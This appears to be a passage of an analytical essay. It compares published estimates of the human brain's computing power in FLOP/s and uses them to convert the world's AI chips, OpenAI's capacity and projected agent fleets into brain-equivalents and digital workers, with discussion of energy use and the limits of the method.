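| Model of a neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
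| Izhikevich's spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network fitted to one cortical neuron | 10^7 | 1 ms | 10^21 |
| Detailed simulation of the same neuron | about 10^10 | 1 ms | 10^24 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic set of equations for the flow of charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks it captures more than is needed to match the brain's abilities, so he uses the computation it requires as his upper figure. Izhikevich says his own two-equation model can reproduce the same firing patterns with about a hundredth of the computation. The range for firing decisions is again 10^13 to 10^17, so including them doesn't change Carlsmith's overall range.

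The two ranges agree only if the last two rows of the table are rejected. Those rows come from research on dendrites, which Carlsmith calls probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions.

### Dendrites and the single-neuron study

Signals on the same branch of a dendrite can strengthen or weaken each other, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. In one set of recordings from living animals, these dendritic spikes occurred five to ten times as often as spikes in the cell body. The models that need little computation leave this out and treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body.

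Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a reason why processing in the dendrites may add little. Dendrites form a tree, and a tree can't have more branching points than tips. In Carlsmith's illustration, a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, at one FLOP each, and then uses 10 FLOP to determine whether it fires, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches first process 100 inputs each in the same way, the total rises only to 1,120. Even a separate branch for every input would raise it at most about elevenfold.

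That argument works if a program does a calculation for every input at every step. It works much less well if operations are counted only for spikes, as Carlsmith does. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each delivering one spike per second, receives on average one spike per millisecond, which counts as one FLOP in Carlsmith's low figure. If a program must also update 100 branches every millisecond, even at one FLOP each, the count rises a hundredfold. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, and points out that many models of dendrites use fewer branches and that a program may not need to update them so often.

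The best-known evidence that dendrites require a lot of computation comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, by David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (*Neuron*, 2021). The paper is also the first study in Beniaguev's thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023). The researchers fed random spikes through 1,278 input channels into a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron, a large cell from the fifth layer of the cortex. They then trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the voltage in the neuron's cell body and when the neuron would fire.

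Small networks failed, but one with seven layers of 128 channels each succeeded. In 99.1% of comparisons between a millisecond in which the simulated neuron fired and one in which it didn't, this network rated a spike as more likely in the former. When the researchers removed the effect of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The difficulty therefore came from what those receptors do in the dendrites rather than from the simulation's overall detail.

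Carlsmith calculated that the large network does about 10 million multiplications and as many additions for every millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2×10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2×10^21 FLOP/s. At that figure, the reference case would amount to 10 brain-equivalents instead of 20 million.

There are good reasons to doubt this figure. The network imitated a simulation, and nobody knows how closely the simulation matches a living cell. The fifth-layer pyramidal neuron is also one of the brain's most elaborate cells, while about four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs. Multiplying by only the cortex's roughly 16 billion neurons would lower the total by a factor of six. Also, the computation needed to predict something isn't the same as the computation it can do. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane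 can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to forecast it.

The original researchers also expected that a smaller network might work, and they published their data so that others could look for one. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues found several smaller networks in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). The seven-layer network has no memory, so it must reprocess a stretch of past input at every step. Spieler's group built a model with internal memory units that fade at different rates, much as a neuron's voltage does. It reached the same accuracy with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network. A version that first adds up neighbouring inputs, as a dendritic branch does, needed about 8,000.

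Spieler and colleagues found that a small program could closely match the simulated neuron, despite the neuron's complexity. The program needed around 20 memory units, more than neuroscientists' usual simplified models have, and its accuracy fell sharply when they reduced its non-linear processing of inputs.

If a model uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, the version with 8,000 parameters takes 1.6×10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, and the version with 53,000 takes about 10^8. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 1.6×10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. That is roughly 200 to 1,200 times less than the original study implied, but still 16 to 100 times the top of Carlsmith's range. Neuroscientists still dispute whether the brain depends on the exact millisecond of every spike. If it doesn't, the remaining gap might disappear.

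Beniaguev, Segev and London proposed teaching a real neuron a task that should require a large network, such as recognising handwritten digits, as a direct test. The AI researcher Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this. Later chapters of Beniaguev's thesis explore the idea in simulation, first mapping chosen functions onto one neuron and then whole tasks onto networks of realistic neurons. A positive result in living tissue would be much stronger evidence for the high estimates than the fitted network is.

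More recent work has moved from single neurons to networks. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) builds networks from the neuron model of Spieler's group and separately varies the number of neurons and the number of memory units in each neuron. It concludes that the value of matching a neuron's inputs to the layout of the senses depends on how complex the neuron is. If real brains are similar, an estimate of operations per second per neuron based on isolated cells may not apply to a network.

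### Learning, glia and slow chemistry

A computer would also have to match the brain's ability to learn. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, the same as for the spike's immediate effect, which at most doubles the computation needed for the synapses. Rules that strengthen a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The usual method of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. The brain's structure changes slowly. In adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the small outgrowths on which many synapses sit appeared or vanished over two weeks.

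These figures depend on theories of how the brain works, and neuroscientists don't agree on how it learns. Kording suggested that the brain may adjust the channels in a neuron's membrane as well as its synapses. There are many more channels than synapses, so that would raise the estimated number of operations per second considerably.

The other half of the brain's cells are mostly glia. Some glia do more than support neurons, the role biologists long assigned them. In zebrafish, star-shaped glia called astrocytes accumulate evidence that the fish's actions are failing and eventually make it change its behaviour. Neurons also release neuropeptides, larger molecules that spread through the surrounding tissue and affect whole groups of cells.

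Carlsmith accepts that these processes matter but doubts that imitating them takes much computing. Astrocytes can take up to tens of seconds to respond. A neuron may fire several hundred spikes for each packet of neuropeptide it releases, and a signal sent to a whole population of neurons needs less computing than thousands of individual ones. The argument from slowness seems fairly strong to me only in its arithmetic form. A process that happens a thousand times less often than a spike could take a thousand times as many FLOP per event and still only double the total.

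### Levels of emulation

Simulating the brain in more detail takes more computing power. In a 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a model lumping neurons into populations would need 10^15 FLOP/s, and a network of individual spiking neurons 10^18. Tracking the brain's metabolic chemistry would take 10^25, and following the random behaviour of single molecules 10^43.

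An informal poll of participants at a 2007 workshop favoured a level somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolic chemistry. In the reference case, all the world's AI chips together would equal 20,000 brains at the spiking-network level and 1/500 of a brain at the metabolic level.

These figures are for emulating a brain, whereas Carlsmith's are for matching its abilities. Sandberg (2016) explains in *Energetics of the Brain and AI* that emulation makes sense for someone who wants to copy an existing brain or can't find another way to build AI. A copy has to preserve whatever makes that brain different from others, much of which a machine could ignore if it only had to match human abilities.

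### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the operations per second the computer needs for that job to estimate the figure for the whole brain. This doesn't require knowing how neurons work.

Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye that first processes what a person sees. He took its job to be detecting edges and motion, which he thought a computer could do with 10^9 calculations per second. He multiplied this by 100,000 to get 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain, and used that figure to predict when computers would match the brain.

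Both steps are open to question. The retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. The scaling factor depends on whether one compares the retina and the brain by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Carlsmith finds factors from 10^3 to 10^6. Multiplying Moravec's estimate for the retina by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

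Researchers have since trained deep networks to predict the spikes that leave the retina. Carlsmith estimates, with little confidence, that modelling a whole retina this way would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. His retina estimate is at least 10,000 times Moravec's. Moravec probably left out part of what the retina does, and the networks probably use far more computation than necessary.

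A second estimate starts from the visual cortex. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs 10^10 FLOP/s to classify images at a human pace. Carlsmith's middle case multiplies this by 100, to 10^12 FLOP/s, because the classifier doesn't fully match human vision. He then assumes that classifying images takes up 1% of the visual cortex, which holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. Classification would therefore use 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and the whole brain would need 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His other cases range from 10^13 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

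He rightly calls the inputs "very made-up", but the calculation is still of some use as a check. Getting well beyond 10^17 FLOP/s requires assuming that recognising pictures takes up an implausibly small part of the visual system.

### Energy and erased bits

The limit method is an attempt to find a ceiling. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is

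1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 = 3.0×10^-21 joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second. By Landauer's formula for the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, it can erase at most 6.7×10^21 bits per second at body temperature. Sandberg gives a higher limit, 1.6×10^22, because he uses 1.3×10^-21 joules per bit, less than half of what the formula gives at that temperature.

An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it does arithmetic. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer of this kind running on 20 watts could do at most about 7×10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^21 if each operation used 8-bit numbers. With the kind of multiplier circuits engineers build today, the limit would be about 10^19 FLOP/s.

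This isn't a strict ceiling on the brain estimate. The brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and in theory a computer can do a long calculation while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more FLOP than the limit suggests, partly because several experts were confident that the number of bits the brain erases is far larger than the number of FLOP a computer would need to do the same work.

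The actual rate of erasure may be far below the physical limit. In one simple model of spiking neurons, the network loses about one bit per neuron per spike. Sandberg points out that at one spike per neuron per second, a whole brain would lose about 10^11 bits per second, nearly eleven orders of magnitude below the limit.

Ma and Guo conclude the opposite, that the brain is close to the limit. Their highest estimate, 6.24 exaFLOP/s, starts from a storage capacity of 7.48×10^18 bytes, which they assume the brain can process every 50 milliseconds. At 64 bits per number and three numbers per operation, this does come to about 6.24×10^18 FLOP/s. They calculate that this would need at least 2.37 watts, and compare that with the roughly 3 watts the brain spends on computing and communication. They take the resulting efficiency of 79% as support for their estimate.

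The figure of 6.24 exaFLOP/s deserves little weight because its storage figure assumes that neurons can distinguish moments as short as the Planck time, 5.4×10^-44 seconds, although random noise in a neuron's channels can shift its spikes by milliseconds. The energy comparison doesn't make the estimate more credible, since any lower estimate would also fit within 3 watts. An earlier study cited by Carlsmith found that neurons and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy.

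### Communication between neurons

The communication method estimates the brain's processing from how much information it can move around. Adding arithmetic circuits to a machine without adding connections soon leaves circuits idle, so a machine's communication capacity is some evidence of how much arithmetic is worth having. Carlsmith discusses this method only briefly and didn't check the estimates. Christiano loosely compared the brain's communication with that of Nvidia's V100 chip and found the brain's comparable or worse, which would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less for the brain.

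AI Impacts estimated the brain's processing in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. Engineers measure a supercomputer's TEPS by having it search a large random network of points and links and counting how many links, or edges, it follows each second. If a spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain's rate is between 2×10^13 and 6×10^14 TEPS. The eight leading supercomputers that AI Impacts examined had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and applying this ratio to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s.

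This estimate provides little independent evidence because it nearly repeats the mechanistic calculation. The number of TEPS is the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second, and the supercomputer ratio replaces the FLOP per spike. That ratio of 500 comes from machines built mainly for arithmetic, not from biology. If the brain has proportionally more wiring than a supercomputer, as seems likely, the estimate is too high. TEPS may be more useful for comparing machines with brains directly, without converting to FLOP/s.

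### Whether imitating the mechanism overstates the task

All the higher estimates are based on imitating something the brain does, which may take more computation than the task itself. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person an hour and a computer microseconds. Simulating every neuron the person used would take vastly more operations than sorting the list directly.

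In a few simple nervous systems, biologists know what the task is. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that drive its muscles. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythm, so a program that only had to reproduce the rhythm could ignore most of those details. In locusts, a neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions appears to use its dendrites and cell body to take a logarithm, multiply and add. A computer can do those operations directly, without simulating a dendrite.

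Carlsmith finds such considerations more convincing than the arguments for budgets above 10^17 FLOP/s. Noise and duplication among neurons also suggest a lower budget, as do constraints on evolution, such as having to build a brain from cells and being unable to restart the design.

However, the successes may come from circuits that happen to be easy. Eve Marder, an expert on the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most computer models of it fail to do. A brain estimate also has to cover every task a person can do, including the ones brains do best. Christiano expected that for at least some of these, the brain's method is close to the most efficient possible and uses most of the brain, so there would be no shortcut like the one for sorting a list.

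### Carlsmith's probabilities

The reference case takes its brain estimate from Carlsmith, who considers it "more likely than not" that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain with the right software. He puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10%. These are subjective probabilities, and the first allows for almost a 50% chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is too little.

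In the reference case, his probabilities imply a better than even chance that the world's AI chips amount to at least 20 million brain-equivalents, and a more than 90% chance that they amount to at least 20 brain-equivalents. The table gives the result for several of the estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for one brain | Brain-equivalents in the reference case |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina | 10^14 | 200 million |
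| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 | 2 billion to 200,000 |
| AI Impacts, TEPS | 10^16 to 3×10^17 | 2 million to 67,000 |
| Ma and Guo | 8.6×10^16 to 6.24×10^18 | 230,000 to 3,200 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | 10^18 | 20,000 |
| Neuron model of Spieler and colleagues, scaled up | 1.6×10^18 to 10^19 | 12,500 to 2,000 |
| Seven-layer network for each neuron | 2×10^21 | 10 |

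Carlsmith counts nine published estimates, from Merkle's in 1989 to one by the physicist Max Tegmark in 2017, that all multiply synapses by a firing rate and assign some unit of computation to each spike. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because of different assumptions about the number of synapses and the firing rate. The nine should not be counted as independent evidence, because they would all be wrong if counting spikes at synapses is the wrong way to measure what a brain does.

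## What dividing one by the other shows

Dividing the reference total of 2×10^22 FLOP/s by the published brain estimates gives 2 billion brain-equivalents (a quarter of humanity) at 10^13 FLOP/s per brain, 20 million (a very large city) at 10^15, 200,000 (a small city) at 10^17 and 20 (a school class) at 10^21.

With a spread this wide, an average depends heavily on how it is taken. Suppose a forecaster thinks 10^13, 10^15 and 10^17 are equally likely values of B. Dividing by each value and averaging the three results gives about 670 million brain-equivalents, because the largest result dominates the average. Averaging the three values of B first and then dividing gives about 590,000, because the largest value of B dominates. Both methods look reasonable, but their answers differ by a factor of more than a thousand. A range with a middle value (here, 20 million) is safer than any average.

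People who quote such numbers usually go from "as much capacity as 20 million brains" to "as much thinking as 20 million people", which requires four more assumptions. An operation on a chip must accomplish as much as an operation in the brain estimate. Programs must exist that do what people do. The machines must be free to run them. And a large number of machines must achieve as much as the same number of people working together.

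### Equal operations and equal work

Two AI programs can need very different amounts of computing for the same result. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions at about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at 0.04 cents a question, a drop that Roodman and Bye calculate as 725-fold. No chip improved nearly that much over the same period.

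Across all the tests, the price of reaching a fixed score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at 66% a quarter, and the rate slows to 32% two years later. These declines also reflect cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. But the price of computing fell only about a sixth as fast in the same comparison, and much of the remaining drop presumably comes from programs that need fewer operations.

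The formula for brain-equivalents does not account for software efficiency. If a new program does the same work with a tenth of the operations, the same machines can do ten times as much of that work, but C0/B does not change.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found that prices adjusted for quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell. This finding and Roodman and Bye's can both be right, because theirs concerns the cost of repeating last year's performance, not what customers pay to get a job done.

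Both also depend on benchmarks. When Zhu excluded the benchmarks that models may have seen during training, the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the measured decline.

Carlsmith avoids part of this difficulty by asking only how much computing would be enough, so he doesn't need to equate a chip's multiplication with anything in particular that a neuron does. But his answer depends entirely on having the right software.

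### Whether the programs exist

The ratio counts an unused chip as the same number of brain-equivalents as an identical chip running the best model in the world. In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) estimated that a full simulation of the brain would need more than 10^18 FLOP/s, about the combined power of the fifty fastest supercomputers at the time. He added in a footnote that nobody could simulate a brain anyway, because nobody understood how it works.

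Companies have since avoided that obstacle by training programs that do much of what people do without simulating a brain. The programs still can't do everything. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether leading models can automate AI research, and Stewart (2026) summarised its results as "not yet" in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Whatever the division gives, the machines can't replace anyone at tasks that no program can do.

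Such a program usually has to be trained, and the brain estimate doesn't include training. B is a rate, the FLOP/s needed while the system is working, whereas training uses a total number of FLOP before the system does anything useful. Sharma puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 3×10^26 FLOP, some 300 times the reference case's figure for thirty years of a brain's work.

The whole reference stock, at peak speed, could finish such a run in a little over four hours. No company has the whole stock. A company that spread the run over 100 days would need machines that sustain 3.5×10^19 FLOP/s, and those machines could afterwards run 35,000 brain-equivalents. Forecasters expect a large population of AI workers to follow soon after the first capable one because any company able to train the system already owns enough hardware to run many copies.

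Developers can also trade training compute against running compute. Training a small model for longer takes more compute at the start but less for each later use, while letting a model reason at length does the opposite. A forecaster who uses the brain estimate to predict when machines will match people therefore leaves out a large part of the problem. The estimate does at least measure the right quantity for predicting how many will run.

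### Whether the machines are free

The reference total counts every chip as if it ran at peak speed on the task the forecaster has in mind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used about 44% of its computing capacity to run models and the rest for training and experiments, and that the chips running models reached 5% to 30% of their peak speed. If all the chips in the reference total were used this way, the 20 million brain-equivalents would fall to between 440,000 and 2.6 million.

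Even that capacity already has customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the 3.4 million Nvidia Blackwell chips in GB200 and GB300 systems sold by the end of 2025, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity, could produce. Running the open model Kimi K2.6, they could produce 20 billion tokens a second if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if each contained 128,000, as requests from agents may. Epoch AI calculated these rates from the chips' specifications, then lowered them to fit 111 real measurements, in which the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

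It put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second at current prices. The upper figure is what demand would be if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as some of Apple's engineers may. Proxies for demand were growing about tenfold a year, and capacity about 3.4-fold. A government or company that wanted 20 million brain-equivalents for its own project would have to outbid those users.

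The share of capacity that someone can spare matters as much as the total. AI 2027 forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI on 6% of its computing capacity, each thinking at 50 times human speed. That is equivalent to 50 million thinkers at human speed. But a ratio of capacities can't distinguish a million fast workers from 50 million slow ones, and the fast workers are better at any job in which each step depends on the one before.

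### Whether machines add up as people do

Adding up FLOP/s assumes that a thousand machines, each with a thousandth of a brain's capacity, are equivalent to one brain. This is plainly wrong for phones, because their connections are slow, but much closer to the truth for chips within one data centre. The reference total, though, combines data centres in different countries that belong to competing companies.

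Going from one brain to many raises a different problem, because people and computers share information at very different speeds. Lawrence compares the computing speed of each with its communication speed. He estimates that a person computes at perhaps 10^18 FLOP/s and can speak or read at about 100 bits per second, a ratio of 10^16. A desktop computer computes at 10^10 FLOP/s and communicates at 10^9 bits per second, a ratio of 10. A person would need nearly four months to say what the computer sends in one second.

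Most of what a person knows never reaches anyone else, and people spend much of their effort guessing what others mean. Copies of a model can avoid both problems. Epoch AI points out that millions of digital workers could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do if they learned on the job and pooled what they learned. By this argument, a million brain-equivalents of computing power could be worth more than a million people.

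It could also be worth less, because copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and the thousandth copy may add little to a problem the first couldn't solve. How far these effects offset each other probably depends on the job. A million unrelated customer questions are easier to divide among a million copies than the work of proving one theorem.

### Seven million digital workers

One can also measure what AI programs do and work out how much human work it amounts to, without estimating what a brain does. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried this for OpenAI in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* They divided the number of tokens that the company's models could process in a day by the number that a human worker "processes" in a day of reading, thinking and writing.

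One estimate of the supply of tokens starts from OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, of which about 480,000 were running models. At realistic utilisation, these could perform around 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably used between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, a token would need 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP, so OpenAI could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

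The other estimate was based on usage. ChatGPT handled around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for businesses that connect to the models directly, the total is 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion.

The human side is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, but this assumes that a token of GPT-5's output is worth a token of human thought, which apparently isn't true for software work. On tasks set by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so OpenAI could deploy 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

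Combining these methods, Denain and colleagues estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They caution that the number applies only to tasks that AI could already do, and that OpenAI could not have taken over the jobs of 7 million people.

They then compared this with the older method. Dividing OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day by 86,400 seconds gives 1.16×10^20 FLOP/s. Dividing that by a brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 116,000 workers, which they round to 100,000. They describe this as around 500 times smaller than their own estimate, but their estimate of 7 million is only 60 to 70 times as large. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of about 50 million, and a listing of the article describes the result as "tens of millions", so the 500 may be left over from an earlier draft.

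Part of the remaining gap comes from the length of the working day. The token method divides a machine's output over 24 hours by a person's output over eight, while the brain method compares machines and brains that both run around the clock. Counting the 116,000 round-the-clock brains as eight-hour workers triples the number to about 350,000, which leaves a 20-fold gap.

| How to count the workers on OpenAI's chips in 2025 | Workers |
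|---|---|
| Brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, running day and night | 116,000 |
| The same, in eight-hour days | 350,000 |
| Tokens, at GPT-5's efficiency on METR's tasks | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Epoch AI's combined median | 7 million |
| Tokens, at the speed of human thought | 80 million |

The number of workers also implies how much computing each one needs. If 10^25 FLOP a day supports 7 million workers, each takes 1.4×10^18 FLOP per working day, or 5×10^13 FLOP/s over eight hours. That is a twentieth of the reference value, but within the range of 10^13 to 10^17 that Carlsmith got from counting spikes at synapses. The ends of the 90% interval correspond to about 9×10^14 and 10^12 FLOP/s, so even the more cautious end implies slightly less computing per worker than the reference case assumes.

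The figure of 5×10^13 describes a program on the tasks it is good at, whereas B has to cover everything a brain can do, so it would be a mistake to use the figure as a new brain estimate. For some of the remaining tasks, no amount of extra computing would have helped GPT-5. Still, the figure is evidence that dividing by 10^15 tends to understate how much work the hardware can do where programs do exist. At 5×10^13, the machines that did the 100-day training run could support 700,000 workers at a time instead of 35,000.

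Seven million digital workers would have been more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and hundreds of times the roughly 10,000 people at the leading AI companies, but only about 0.2% of the world's workforce. Whether that is a lot depends on whether they spread through the economy or all work on improving AI.

### Hundreds of millions of agents

A year later, Epoch AI made a larger estimate, covering the whole industry and chips not yet built. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of fast memory for 2025 to 2027 to work out how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalents, could be built, because fast memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. They multiplied the number of chips by the number of agents each can run at once, counting an agent as one continuously running session of a model like those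 behind coding assistants.

Stewart summarises the result as showing that the chips could support 30 million to 170 million agents at once on leading models. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so agents running nonstop would work as many hours as roughly 140 million to 700 million employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

The number of agents the chips can support depends heavily on the model. They support 30 million to 60 million agents running Claude Fable 5, which is the bottom of the range. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they support 1.9 billion agents, which work as many hours as 8 billion people. The number of brain-equivalents would be the same in both cases because the hardware is the same.

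The figures count hours, but an hour of DeepSeek's work is not equivalent to an hour of Claude's or a person's. Li and Bye note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies. In this respect, the estimate is weaker than the OpenAI one, which used METR's tasks in an attempt to measure how much a model gets done.

Falling costs make it hard to give an estimate of the agent population that holds for more than a few months. If the cost of a given level of performance keeps dropping 13-fold a year, then within a year or so a cheap model should do what a leading model does now, and the same chips could run several times as many agents of today's quality. They may not, because Zhu's result suggests that buyers spend the savings on longer reasoning, and companies may prefer to run fewer, better agents.

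There also has to be enough demand for the agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the computing capacity served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. AI developers' revenues, growing fivefold annually, would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows faster or prices fall, many of the agents will have no work.

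### Twenty watts

An H100 draws up to 700 watts and the brain draws 20. The reference case counts one H100 as one brain-equivalent, so the brain appears to be 35 times as efficient. Sharma gives about 1,000 watts for Nvidia's B200 and 1,800 to 2,300 for its successor. Sharma also compares the brain with what AI hardware sustains in real use, finds the brain more efficient by 1.5 to 3.5 orders of magnitude, and remarks that the brain is still ahead after a decade of rapid progress.

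The ranking, however, comes straight from the brain estimate. Nobody has measured how many operations a brain performs per joule. The figure is B divided by 20 watts, and the comparison gives back whatever went into it:

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | FLOP per joule | Compared with an H100 at 1.4×10^12 FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5×10^11 | The H100 is 3 times as efficient |
| 10^15 | 5×10^13 | The brain is 35 times as efficient |
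| 10^17 | 5×10^15 | The brain is 3,500 times as efficient |
| 10^21 | 5×10^19 | The brain is 35 million times as efficient |

Sandberg made this objection in 2016, writing that assuming an operation count and then calculating the energy needed "will give you any answer you want". He was replying to the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued that a computer as capable as a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity used. Krauss estimated that computers' efficiency doubled every three years and would need 40 doublings to match the brain's, which would take about 120 years.

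Krauss didn't state an estimate of the brain's computing power, so Sandberg inferred one. Computers at the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation on average, and at that rate 10 terawatts would power 4×10^20 operations per second, which is higher than nearly all published estimates. With the better graphics chips of the day, the figure would be 10^22. But such chips could already transcribe speech fairly well, and on Krauss's assumption one of them had about a hundred-billionth of a brain's capacity. Speech recognition is a small part of what a brain does, but surely a larger part than that. Sandberg also cited Koomey's law, which says that the energy needed per operation halves every 1.57 years. That alone would cut the 120 years to 63.

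Using the reference value of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and the 10^12 FLOP per joule that Sharma considers realistic for 2026 reduces the 10 terawatts to one kilowatt, a factor of 10 billion. Better hardware accounts for a factor of 25,000 and the lower brain estimate for the other 400,000, so Krauss's conclusion depended more on his estimate of the brain than on the computers of his time.

Energy per unit of work is a better comparison where there is a program to measure. If OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents drew 700 watts each, they used 336 megawatts. That is 2,900 watts for each of 116,000 brain-equivalents, or 48 watts for each of 7 million digital workers. A human brain uses 20 watts. These figures leave out cooling and training, and the 7 million is very uncertain, but the brain's apparent advantage may partly come from assuming that machines need as much computation as brains to do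 the same work.

Sandberg concludes that the brain proves only that a system this efficient can exist. Other systems could use far less or far more energy to do the same mental work, and a forecaster can't tell which from the brain's 20 watts.

### What the ratio is good for

Sharma's paper, a recent and fairly careful defence of measuring computing power in brains, adapts a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for ranking civilisations by the power they command. A Type I civilisation commands about 10^16 watts, the power that reaches a planet from its star, and present-day humanity uses about 2×10^13. For computing, Sharma multiplies a civilisation's power by the fraction it uses for computation and by the operations it gets per joule.

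If humanity devoted all its present energy to computing, it would get 2×10^25 FLOP/s, or 2 billion brain-equivalents at Sharma's central estimate of 10^16 FLOP/s each. A Type I civilisation that devoted 1% of its energy to computing would have 10 billion brain-equivalents. Sharma calls such figures ceilings on physical capacity and warns that most data-centre computing serves video, payments and ordinary business software. He puts the combined uncertainty at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude either way.

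This seems a harmless way to picture large numbers, and it has one advantage, which is that B cancels out when a forecaster uses the same brain estimate to compare two dates or two countries. A stock of chips that grows tenfold has ten times the brain-equivalents at any value of B, so a wrong estimate doesn't affect the comparison.

The number is misleading on its own. Sharma concludes that physical capacity does not limit machine cognition, since today's energy could support far more of it than people use. That is true of current use, but 2 billion brain-equivalents is only a quarter of one per living person, even if every power station and oil well in the world supplied computers. With a brain estimate of 10^15 it would be more than two per person, and with 10^17 one for every 41 people. Sharma's own range of brain estimates therefore leaves open whether there would be enough energy for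 everyone to have a brain-equivalent.

It is also easy to lose track of how much computing power a brain-equivalent represents. Sharma gives 100,000 to 10 million brain-equivalents for 2024 in one passage and "tens of millions" for 2025 in another. At the central brain estimate, even 10 million brain-equivalents would require 10^23 FLOP/s, nine times the top of the range Sharma calculated for 2024.

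The ratio is more useful for testing whether hardware is holding AI back, because a very rough answer can be enough. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that 10^21 FLOP/s per brain is too low, and even at that level the world's AI chips amount to 20 brains. So the hardware to *run* one system with human abilities very probably exists, and if no such system exists, the cause lies in software or training. Fifty years ago, the same test would have shown just as clearly that hardware was the limit.

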